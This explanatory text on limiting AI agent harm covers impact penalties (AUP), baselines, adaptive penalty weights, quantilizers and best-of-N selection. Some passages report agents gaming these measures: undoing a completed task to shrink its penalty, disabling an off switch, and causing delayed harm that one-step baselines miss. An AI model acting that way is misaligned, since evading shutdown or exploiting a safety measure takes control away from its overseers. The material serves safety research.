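Suppose an agent needs storage space. It can delete an old database for a reward of 1 or rent more space for a reward of 0.9. There are two auxiliary goals, and if the agent does nothing it could later earn 10 on either. Deleting the database lowers one of these to 2, while renting lowers the other to 9. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the choices score as follows:

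| Action | Change in attainable reward | Penalty before weighting | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the database | 8 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Rent space | 1 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty leads the agent to rent. But if a spending cap ruled out renting, the agent would delete the database, because 0.73 is still more than it would get by doing nothing. With a fixed weight, the method penalises impact but does not cap it.

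Turner and colleagues tested the idea on small grids where an agent could, for example, push a crate irretrievably into a corner. As few as five randomly generated goals were enough to deter side effects. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its target, because finishing the task also ended its chance to pursue the other goals. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that an agent that preserves its current abilities also has less reason to gather power.

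### How an agent can score well and still do harm

The result depends heavily on the baseline, the state of affairs with which the measure compares each action.

| Baseline | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the task began | The agent prevents changes that would have happened anyway |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent finishes the job and then undoes it |
| The result of doing nothing for one step | The agent causes harm that takes effect later |

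Turner and colleagues illustrate the second row with a robot that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would be gone if the robot had never acted, so the robot can collect its reward and then throw the vase away to reduce the penalty. Comparing with a single step of inaction instead removes that incentive, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) confirmed this for several measures.

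The one-step comparison can badly underestimate delayed effects. In one test, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled a switch within two steps. If it waited one step, it would still have time to disable the switch, so disabling it immediately appeared to change very little. With the discount factor used in the experiments, the penalty before scaling was 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would have given 250. The basic version of AUP failed this test. A version that simulates several steps ahead can detect the difference, but it needs a good predictive model.

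Penalising only losses of ability doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, because an agent that avoids it gains ability compared with one that accepts it. In the 2018 tests, agents whose penalty counted only losses disabled the off switch under the never-acted baseline, while those whose penalty counted any change did not.

AUP also measures what the agent could still achieve, which may have little to do with what other people lose. A false tip to the police can waste hours of detectives' time and leave the agent's options almost unchanged. The designer could add a goal that depends on detectives' time, but only if they anticipated this kind of harm.

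### Adjusting the penalty to meet a target

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to agents built on language models. They replace the auxiliary goals, whose values are hard to compute, with scores from several overseers. An overseer can be a smaller model or a simple safety rule. The penalty on an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each action the system updates the weight on the penalty:

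λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate and η is the step size. This is much like the multiplier rule from constrained reinforcement learning, except that it runs during deployment. Adding up the updates over T actions gives

average violation rate = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT)

The last term shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays bounded, which it does if the default is safe and a large enough λ always makes the agent choose it. The guarantee needs no assumption about which situations the agent will meet. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests whether agents behave ethically, the method substantially reduced violations, kept violation rates close to their targets, and preserved reward.

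The guarantee still holds only on average. With a target of 2%, one violation raises λ by the same amount that 49 safe actions lower it, so the system accepts about one violation in every fifty actions. If nobody reports a violation, the system records a safe action and relaxes the penalty. Doing nothing by default can also cause harm halfway through a job, for example when the workshop's agent has cancelled one supplier but not yet ordered from the next.

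### Limiting how hard the agent searches

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what employees typically do, ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction q. It doesn't try to measure harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

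Suppose each action a has an unknown cost c(a), which is never negative, and p(a) is its probability under the trusted distribution. Suppose also that the cost averages at most 1 under that distribution, so the sum of p(a)c(a) is at most 1. Because the quantilizer samples from only a fraction q of the distribution, it multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q and drops the rest. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Therefore

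expected cost ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) ≤ 1/q

With q = 0.1 the expected cost is at most 10, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100.

Suppose employees choose equally often among 100 possible orders, one of which has a hidden cost of 100, so the average hidden cost is 1. If that order also looks the most profitable, an ordinary optimiser always picks it, at a cost of 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random, with equal probability, among the ten orders that look most profitable, so its expected cost is 10. The principal doesn't need to know which order is bad or why.

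Reducing q usually brings diminishing gains in reward. If the expected rewards follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.67. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 therefore increases the gain over the mean by about half but allows ten times the harm.

Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on probabilities earns more expected reward. *When to use quantilization*, which restates the results, explains why a penalty on unusual actions doesn't guarantee a limit on hidden harm. The agent still chooses the single action with the highest score after the penalty. If employees take that action once in a million cases, it could do a million units of hidden harm while the average across employees' actions was still 1.

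### Where the bound stops helping

The bound is relative to the trusted distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution already includes many violations. In the toner tests by Okamoto and colleagues, the agents complied with the regulation 70% of the time without added pressure. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 used such behaviour as its base and favoured cheap offers, it could break the rule every time. The bound would not prevent this, because ten times the 30% violation rate is more than 100%.

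Hidden benefits can also make a quantilizer more harmful than the employees it samples from. Suppose half of employees' actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer may pick only from the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only directly imitating the trusted behaviour has any guarantee. If losses have a known maximum, full optimisation may be better.

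Long tasks weaken the bound much more. Suppose harm comes only from a particular combination of five orders, such as one large purchase split to avoid an approval rule. If the agent quantilizes each order separately with q = 0.1, that combination can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under the trusted behaviour. If each order instead causes harm on its own, the total harm grows at most tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the best policy.

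Language model systems already use something close to quantilization when they generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. No response can then be more than N times as likely as it would be in a single draw. In tests by Wachi and colleagues, raising N from 1 to 256 increased the share of unsafe selections from 9.1% to only 13.4%, although the bound would have allowed 100% by N = 11. The bound is most informative about harms that are very rare in a single draw.

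Newer work changes other parts of the scheme. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the search but lowers the scores of responses unlike the model's usual ones, where the reward model is least reliable. This works as long as responses that exploit the reward model are rated as highly unfamiliar. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) replaces the single trusted distribution with several models, of which only some need to be safe. It also allows the system to abstain, though each abstention leaves a task undone. A principal who can't vouch for any one model might still assume that most of a group are safe.

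### The four limits compared

| What is limited | What the principal must know | What the limit bounds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | The loss it can accept and the most each action can cost | Total use of one resource | Harm that costs little or replaces spending |
| Actions | Which actions are acceptable, or how the agent is biased | The kind or size of each action | Bad choices within the permitted set, and harmful combinations |
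| Impact | A safe baseline, a way to score changes and the right penalty | Nothing with a fixed penalty; the average rate of detected violations with an adjustable one | Delayed effects, and losses to others that the scores don't reflect |
| Optimisation | A trusted distribution in which average harm is low | Expected hidden cost, at 1/q times the trusted average | Harm that is already common, or that arises from many decisions together |

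A spending cap is the easiest to set. Forbidding an action works better against a known, serious harm, such as deleting live records. Limits on impact and optimisation are meant to prevent harms nobody has listed, but they need a baseline or a trusted distribution that many principals don't have. They also have a much shorter record of use with deployed agents.

Adding one limit can weaken another. Suppose employees who need data for a report buy the $8 licence 90% of the time, ask for help 8% of the time and scrape the data 2% of the time. As before, the licence earns 10, scraping earns 9 and does 9 units of harm, and asking earns nothing. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 copies the employees' best tenth and always buys the licence. What happens under a $5 spending cap depends on how the system treats purchases it can't afford:

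| Arrangement | Chance of scraping | Average harm | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending cap | 0% | 0 | 1.8 |
| $5 cap, system removes the licence from the list of actions | 100% | 9 | 18 |
| $5 cap, system keeps the licence on the list as a declined payment | 20% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If the system removes the licence, scraping's share of the available actions grows from 2% to 20%, which is enough to fill the top tenth. If the licence stays on the list as a purchase that fails and earns nothing, the original bound still holds. In the other 80% of cases, the agent buys nothing or asks for help, and the principal has to decide whether the data is worth $8.
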